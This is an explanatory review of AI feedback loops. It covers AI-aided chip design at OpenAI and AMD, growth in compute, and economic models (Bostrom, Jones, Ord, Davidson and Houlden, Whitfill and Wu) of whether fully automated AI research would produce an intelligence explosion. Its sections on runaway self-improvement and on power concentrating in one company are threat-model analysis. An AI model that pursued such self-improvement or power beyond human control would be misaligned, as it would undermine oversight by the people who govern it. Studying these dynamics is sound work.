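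### Chip design

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may take over part of chip design sooner than the expected order implies. Engineers describe a digital circuit in text that resembles a computer program. Software then converts the text into a circuit and calculates its area, speed and power use. This software can quickly test whether a change proposed by an AI model helps, without a factory having to make the chip.

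On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published its own account of such work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. It covers Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip, work with AMD, and a test in which a model designed a processor core from a written specification. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the details in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI had used GPT-4o on Jalapeño since early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that, across the whole chip, the models' changes shrank the vector units' circuits by about 13% and those of the matrix units, which do most of a neural network's arithmetic, by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

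For AMD, the models rewrote the circuit descriptions of important blocks in its flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI says the work achieved about a year of normal design progress in under five months. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. The gains on blocks of a future CPU were below 10%. The 14% figure is the best result on individual blocks, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies it to the whole GPU.

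In these cases, AI models helped improve the hardware that will run similar models, but the gains are modest next to the industry's normal growth. Even if the whole GPU delivered 14% more computing, that would equal about seven weeks of growth at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

The step from a finished design to working data centres is slower. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, when the designers hand the plans to the factory, in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of its type. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, puts the saving at half the usual development time. AI explains only part of this speed, since OpenAI also credits close work between its software and hardware teams and the expertise of its partner Broadcom. The company planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o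 began to help, and by then its latest models were several generations newer than GPT-4o.

One small batch of better chips does little for AI research, because the existing stock is so large. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the industry would need about 12 months to make as many chips as it had already made, although a laboratory could benefit sooner by using the new ones for its most important training runs. Research on chipmaking machines, such as ASML's, takes longer than chip design to produce better chips, because someone has to build the improved machines and install them in factories first.

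### The full loop, with people running it

No robot workforce builds chip factories yet, so the physical loop moves at the speed of human industry, which is already high. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reports that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

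The quarterly figure measures new capacity. The total stock has grown faster on average, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, as Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but that average includes the surge of 2023. Over a more recent year, the stock grew 2.6 times, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips are better at running models than their raw speed suggests. A laboratory whose capacity grew at that rate could run 4.6 times as many copies of the same research agent after one year, even without improving its software.

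Growth of this kind does not show that AI is driving the loop, because people still do the building and investors pay for it. The pace also depends on slow projects that begin long before they add any computing capacity. For example, OpenAI and AMD announced a plan for 6 gigawatts of GPUs in October 2025, and in July 2026 they still expected the first part to come online in the second half of that year.

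To gauge how fast robots could reproduce computing hardware, Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies, which reach adulthood in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day. A well-fed population can double its total number of brains in about a day, so a sort of computer can already be copied very quickly. They concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and that machines able to make flexible computers may need longer. The example leaves most of the engineering questions unanswered, but it is evidence against the idea that computing hardware inherently takes years to reproduce.

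### Room to grow, and who would own it

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go before it meets physical limits. They measure this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

For software, they suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while it learns, so AI could become five orders of magnitude more efficient by matching the brain. They guess that another seven are possible beyond that, for a total of 12. Better chips could add about six more before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information. Only about two of those six are available with current chip technology. More chips could add five orders of magnitude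 using energy captured on Earth, and another nine by capturing all of the sun's output.

In recent years, a gain of three orders of magnitude has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software improvements alone could produce up to four such advances. This estimate is very uncertain because more than half of it depends on a guess about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. The physical estimates are better supported but describe a much slower process. If computing power grew 2.5 times a year, it would take about 28 years to use up the 11 orders of magnitude available from better chips and Earth's energy.

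The loops also differ in who would control them. A software explosion needs only chips that already exist, so power would go to whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. It would most likely happen in the United States, which by Epoch AI's count has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. An explosion that also needed better chips would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The full loop would also need mining, construction and energy, so it would involve countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect power to be most concentrated in a software explosion and most widely spread in the full loop.

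This holds best if the software loop fades early. In one of their own scenarios, a large software explosion comes first and produces technology that greatly speeds up the other two loops. The company that led it might then be able to buy out its suppliers or do without them. The full loop also spreads power among owners and governments more than among ordinary people. Today a chip factory needs thousands of workers, who can strike or quit, but it would need none once robots had completed the loop.

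## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

As AI gets better at research, a laboratory can apply more research effort, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each advance arrives sooner than the last, whereas progress continues but slows down if difficulty grows faster. Good's argument left open which would happen, and later writers have tried to state the conditions exactly.

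### Effort divided by resistance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reduced the problem to a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, also lists how long he thought AI might take to go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

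Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, applies the ratio of effort to resistance to a system that does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to intelligence. Suppose the system gains 10 points a year at level 100. If resistance stays constant, growth is exponential, and the system gains 20 points a year at level 200. If resistance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the system gains 40 points a year at level 200, and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. If resistance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra resistance cancels the extra effort, and the system still gains 10 points a year.

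Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that Bostrom had overlooked rising resistance, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also argued that prediction, a skill any intelligent system needs, has limits. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, no algorithm can run faster than its hardware allows, and better data has to come from the outside world. He concluded that an intelligence explosion through software alone was very unlikely. But a limit matters only when the system gets near it, and AI software has had plenty of room to improve so far. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), better algorithms made it possible by 2026 to match OpenAI's early model GPT-2 at predicting text with 1/700 of the training compute needed in 2019.

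Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance were also weak. He suggested that a human-level machine with internet access could read very fast and learn a great deal. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why it would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, which is roughly what happened with pretraining. Other participants complained that the argument had no numbers. Without units for effort and resistance, we cannot use the ratio to tell whether a particular loop will accelerate.

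### The growth model

Recent work fills this gap with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Then:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, normally no more than 1, represents crowding, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes a team of fixed size 32% longer than the one before.

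When humans do the research, they usually offset this difficulty by hiring more researchers. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, A eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute the laboratory has and how efficiently its software uses it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

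dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, A is the only term on the right side of the equation that changes. When λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves. When they are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, growth slows, but A keeps rising.

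Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, uses r differently in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where it stands for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the returns to research. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but they differ everywhere else. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, the returns to research are 2, while Ord's r is 1.25.

Ord's exponent does have a useful meaning. Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. A 1% improvement in A speeds up discovery by 0.5% because it supplies more AI labour, and by another 0.6% because each new idea improves software that is already better. The total of 1.1% is more than the 1% by which A has grown, so A's growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues generalise this method to loops with many parts. They multiply the strengths of the links around each loop, add the results, and check whether the total exceeds 1.

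They also apply it to Good's argument. Even if AI did all the research, r could be below 1, in which case progress would slow down. A total above 1 today doesn't guarantee acceleration later either, because the links can weaken as some input runs short. They roughly estimate that the loop is now below the threshold but getting stronger.

### More researchers or better ones

The growth model measures AI by its efficiency, so a better AI counts as more copies of the same AI. Ord therefore calls the model's runaway case a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence.

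In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating more researchers as a substitute for better ones. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability determines how many tasks AI can do, and efficiency determines how much work a chip does on those tasks.

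In this model, progress in AI's efficiency and progress in the range of tasks it can do each have their own returns, and both returns must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate indefinitely. If AI became a thousand times more efficient but still could not decide which results to trust, finished experiments would have to wait for the few people who could. If AI learned to do nearly every task but became no more efficient, the laboratory would have to spread the same chips over more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour would not grow. When Tadepalli fitted the model to recent data, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion.

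The two views are compatible. Ord's lower bound assumes that AI already does all the research, while Tadepalli's model describes the period before that, when a shortage of human judgement can still limit progress, however much cheap AI labour is available.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. In the growth model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, this factor is about 0.93, so each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last. If β is 0.6 instead, the factor is about 1.07, so each doubling is about 7% longer. The last row of the table shows a much more extreme loop, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

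| Loop | r | 2nd doubling | 11th doubling | 21st doubling | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | 1.25 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 15 years |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 0.83 | 12.9 months | 2 years | 4 years | No limit |
| Each doubling takes half as long | No finite value | 6 months | 8.6 hours | 30 seconds | 2 years |

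The first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. The total is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, at which point A mathematically reaches infinity.

For most of those years, however, the loop would not look like an explosion. The first ten doublings would take 7.5 years, compared with 10 years at a constant pace. A would then be a thousand times its starting value, and each doubling would still take six months. If the software could improve by at most 12 orders of magnitude, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed, growth would stop after about 40 doublings and 14 years, and the last doubling would take less than a month.

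A fading loop can also achieve a great deal. With β = 0.6, the first ten doublings take almost 14 years and the next ten almost 28, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within the first 14 years. The threshold at r = 1 separates acceleration from deceleration, and progress can be important on either side of it.

### Solomonoff's faster loop

The extreme case in the table comes from Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, so once artificial researchers matched human ones in number, costs would halve in two years instead of four.

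In Ord's simple version of this, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles how fast they think and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, and the whole series is over within four years. The growth model can match this only with λ = 1 and β = 0, which would mean that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. But improving chips has required more and more researchers and money, and each new generation takes time to manufacture.

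Solomonoff's own equations also include a budget. If a year's spending bought enough AI, at the prices of the starting date, to equal the whole human computer science community, the equations would reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the money, they would take a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop, not the budget. Solomonoff wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

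In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with double the capacity might do more than double the science, because its parts could share everything in full detail, while human colleagues have to put their ideas into words. λ would then be above 1, and the loop would be much stronger than economists usually assume. Separate AI agents that exchange written messages would not have this advantage.

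### Loops that turn in steps

The growth model assumes that every small improvement immediately makes the researchers better. In a laboratory, the same AI model keeps doing the research until its successor is ready. Ord's main result, published in August 2026, is that this delay removes most of the infinities from the growth model.

He calls the time for one full turn of the loop its generation time. He illustrates this with a microphone placed 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound from the speaker enters the microphone, comes out louder, and enters the microphone again. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, though the rise seems smooth. A smooth equation works well enough when steps are this short, but in AI a step may last months.

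Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every six months. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second is four times as good as the first, the third is eight times as good as the second, and so on. After five years and ten releases, A has risen by a factor of 2⁵⁵, or about 36 million billion, and the average time per doubling has fallen from six months to 18 days. But A is still finite. A loop with a fixed generation time never reaches infinity, however large the improvements become, because only a finite number of releases can happen before any given date.

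For growth to reach a vertical asymptote, the loop must turn infinitely many times before some date, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Shrinking towards zero is not enough. If the turns take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 2 years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, although very slowly. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A eventually passes every level.

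The size of each improvement matters little. If the generation times shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing gains can add up to infinite improvement in a finite time, as long as their total has no limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner.

In the worked example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the smooth model reaches infinity after 15 years. Ord's result implies that if each turn of the loop takes at least six months, the same returns still give growth that eventually overtakes any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

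Smooth equations can also produce growth of this intermediate kind, though only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the community's size, because people learn from one another. A then grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially, but it never reaches infinity. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, found this more plausible than a true infinity because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

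### Where the speeding up would end

Ord expects useful loops to reach a minimum generation time, probably well above zero, because the fastest loops soon stop producing gains unless someone also changes the model.

Suppose each turn of the loop improves A by 5%. If a turn takes six months, A grows by about 10% a year. If automation gradually cuts the turn to one week, there are 52 turns a year and A grows almost thirteenfold each year. The growth rate rises while the turns are getting shorter. Once they reach the one-week minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.

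This gives an intelligence explosion a distinctive shape, which Ord divides into four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and AI improves exponentially at a machine pace.
4. Improvements run out, and growth levels off.

The shape depends on assuming that each turn improves A by a constant percentage. If each turn instead added a constant amount, A would grow linearly once the generation time stopped falling. Either way, the dramatic acceleration lasts only while the turns keep getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

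### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

Ord warns that measuring whether r exceeds 1 would not settle whether growth reaches infinity. That depends on the returns at every future level of A, and a measurement covers only the levels that AI has already passed through. Returns may weaken or improve at later levels. He still counts a measured acceleration as limited evidence for an explosion, but he thinks researchers should also watch how the returns are changing and how far generation times could fall.

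A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth will become infinite at some finite date. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that, and so on forever, it would eventually outgrow any exponential, but its growth curve would still have no vertical asymptote.

Noisy data make the problem worse when r is close to 1. In the worked example, software would improve 9.4-fold in the first three years with β = 0.4 and 7-fold with β = 0.6. These loops are hard to tell apart with rough data, even though the first is heading for infinity and the second is slowing down. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

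Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the odds that a program will beat a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

Some scales can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite if the system gets 100% of its tasks right. Ord thinks that the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, has a similar weakness. It records how long a task takes a skilled person if an AI can complete it at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, not infinite intelligence or even human-level ability in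 every field.

A feedback loop that fades could still be dangerous. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and then added nothing more. Progress would not accelerate after the initial jump, but society would face ten years' worth of AI progress every year. Ord considers that fast enough to create many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

### How much progress could fit into one year

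Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to quantify such a jump and what would follow it. Their simulation begins when AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives the laboratory 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the laboratory's compute then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check safety or legal risks.

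Two additions to the growth model lower r. The first is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. The second is a ceiling on software, which makes r fall steadily as the software improves and reach zero at the ceiling. The simulation draws four uncertain quantities at random from the following ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
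| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because of crowding and scarce compute. In a simple version of Davidson and Houlden's model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only another 2.8 times, since they duplicate each other's work. Together these make research about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also used a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

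They conclude that, once AI has fully automated the research, there is about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from better software and more compute combined. They assume that each contributed half, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to equal three years overall. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

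The 60% figure depends mostly on the initial speed-up, and less on acceleration than the term "intelligence explosion" suggests. With the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. If software improved eight times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, it would deliver four years of overall progress. The forecast of three years of progress in one could therefore still be right if r is slightly below 1. Ten years of progress in one usually requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

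Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The distance to the ceiling is largely a guess. They also tested a version in which AI takes over the research gradually, starting earlier, when returns are stronger and there is more room for improvement. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%.

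Their treatment of training time is open to Ord's objection. They assume that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would bring a doubling every 11 days, while a large training run takes three months. In another version of the simulation, the laboratory uses some of its software improvements to shorten training, and the training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This barely changes the results, but this version sets no minimum training time.

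If training a new model took at least three months, a laboratory could train at most four in a year, one after another. Fitting three years of progress into that year would require each model to advance as far as AI recently did in nine months. Fitting in ten years of progress would require each to advance by two and a half years' worth, which is most of the progress from the first ChatGPT to o3.

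## Diminishing returns, scarce compute and the strength of the loop

In the growth model, a fully automated software loop speeds up only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. No such loop exists yet, so economists estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast a given kind of software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### Estimating r from past research

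The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. This shortcut can mislead badly, as it does for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured Stockfish's research effort by the number of tests per day. Tests per day grew by 23% a year while the program's efficiency grew by 55%, so division gives an r of about 2.4. They then fitted the growth model to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The estimate fell to 0.83, though its margin of error includes 1.

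For each of four other kinds of software, they had only a single average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the model.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
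| Solvers for logical formulas | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Each field has only one rate of improvement, so nobody can check whether the growth model fits it.

Erdil and colleagues also analysed 66 years of productivity growth in the United States, and by the usual statistical standard they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on it. Research presumably does matter, but productivity and the number of researchers rose so smoothly together that, for separating the effects of crowding and growing difficulty, the 66 years of data were about as informative as three independent observations.

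Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, bases a forecast on these figures. It gives most weight to computer vision, where r is about 1.4, because that is the closest of the fields to today's leading AI. It then raises the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as ways to make a model think faster, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a best guess for r of 1 to 4, which Eth and Davidson lower to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would be fixed in a software explosion. The adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

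Even the lower half of that range allows fast progress for a while. Suppose full automation cuts software's doubling time to one month, and r is 0.7. If we ignore crowding, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. Despite this slowdown, the software becomes about 30 times better within a year.

### A newer estimate and its hidden assumption

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence. Its co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% range extends below 1.

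Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality in a fully automated loop would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today after 17 months.

This result also depends on λ, the exponent that represents crowding, which the calculation sets at 1.40. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that they help each other more than they get in each other's way. Most economists assume the opposite. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 44 months instead of 17.

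However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate speedup from a much larger workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents have used roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

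Their review lists several reasons why the true r might differ from the estimates. Counting the authors in one field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas that field borrowed. Most estimates cover training efficiency but ignore gains from post-training and better tools, and including these would raise r. The most serious problem is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore not have happened with a fixed supply of chips.

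### What unlimited researchers could do with fixed compute

The compute objection starts from the fact that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, the simplest formula that includes both is:

research effort = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here γ is the share of research spending that goes on compute. A rough guess for a leading laboratory is two-thirds. At that share, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26%, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop accelerates only if (1−γ) × r is greater than 1. A compute share of two-thirds therefore cuts the returns to a third of their value. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r become 0.4 to 0.63, so the loop fades.

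This formula still allows labour to replace compute without limit, although each extra researcher adds less. If the two substitute poorly, research effort reaches a ceiling. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula becomes:

F = (0.5 K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort. When σ is 0.5, all the exponents equal −1, and the formula simplifies to:

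F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so F is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 1. It then adds AI researchers but no chips.

| Labour (L) | Sum, with K = 1 | Research effort (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005) | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0) | 2 |

Even unlimited labour would only double research effort, because most of the new researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish. An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, would then be impossible.

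However, the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives 2 when σ is 0.5, 8 when σ is 0.75 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Any value below 1 stops the explosion in the long run, unless new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own. But an elasticity of 0.9 would still allow a very large burst of progress before scarce compute ended it.

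Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute can easily substitute for labor. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, high enough that scarce compute would not prevent an explosion.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading model. If a laboratory's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

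The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no figures for each company's research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

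### Getting more from the same chips

A laboratory short of compute could run smaller experiments. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If experiments that use a thousandth of the compute are informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many.

A laboratory with abundant AI researchers could also choose its experiments better. Forethought's report suggests that these researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and compare each result with every earlier one. If half of a laboratory's compute goes on faulty or pointless runs, eliminating them would double the useful results. But the laboratory can remove that waste only once, and a loop that accelerates for years needs continuing gains.

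Better algorithms might supply those gains. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same improvement would also make the leading model more powerful. A twofold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of a given size, but it also doubles the effective size of its next model. If useful experiments must grow with that model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Extrapolating from small experiments has a similar limit. A fixed thousandfold reduction in the compute each experiment needs would allow more experiments but wouldn't change the long-run conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

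The objection therefore depends on whether the experiments needed for further progress must get larger as the leading model does. Work on agent tools and some post-training needs little compute, so the objection may not apply to it. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, and want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders cannot calculate r properly without those figures.

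### Thorstad's philosophical case

Thorstad adds an objection about the standard of proof to these economic doubts. He challenges the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI's general intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such a claim starts with a low probability, so its supporters need strong evidence for it and not just a showing that it is physically possible. That demand is fair for infinite growth, but it has less force against a forecast of three years' progress in one year, which requires much less.

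Thorstad then argues that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Having AI do the research would not remove this difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Thorstad also points to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold to keep up that pace.

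But Moore's law also shows that diminishing returns alone do not make a loop fade. The eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do all of their own research, the growth model would predict acceleration, even though each advance was harder than the last. This estimate uses the same rough division that overstated r threefold for chess, and much of the effort was spending on equipment, which a software loop could not increase.

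The bottleneck argument holds that the parts of research that nobody can speed up limit the pace of the whole. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrank to nothing and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. The same limit in research would still allow ten years of progress in one. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work, and at 99% it would be a hundredfold speed-up. According to Chan and colleagues, theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

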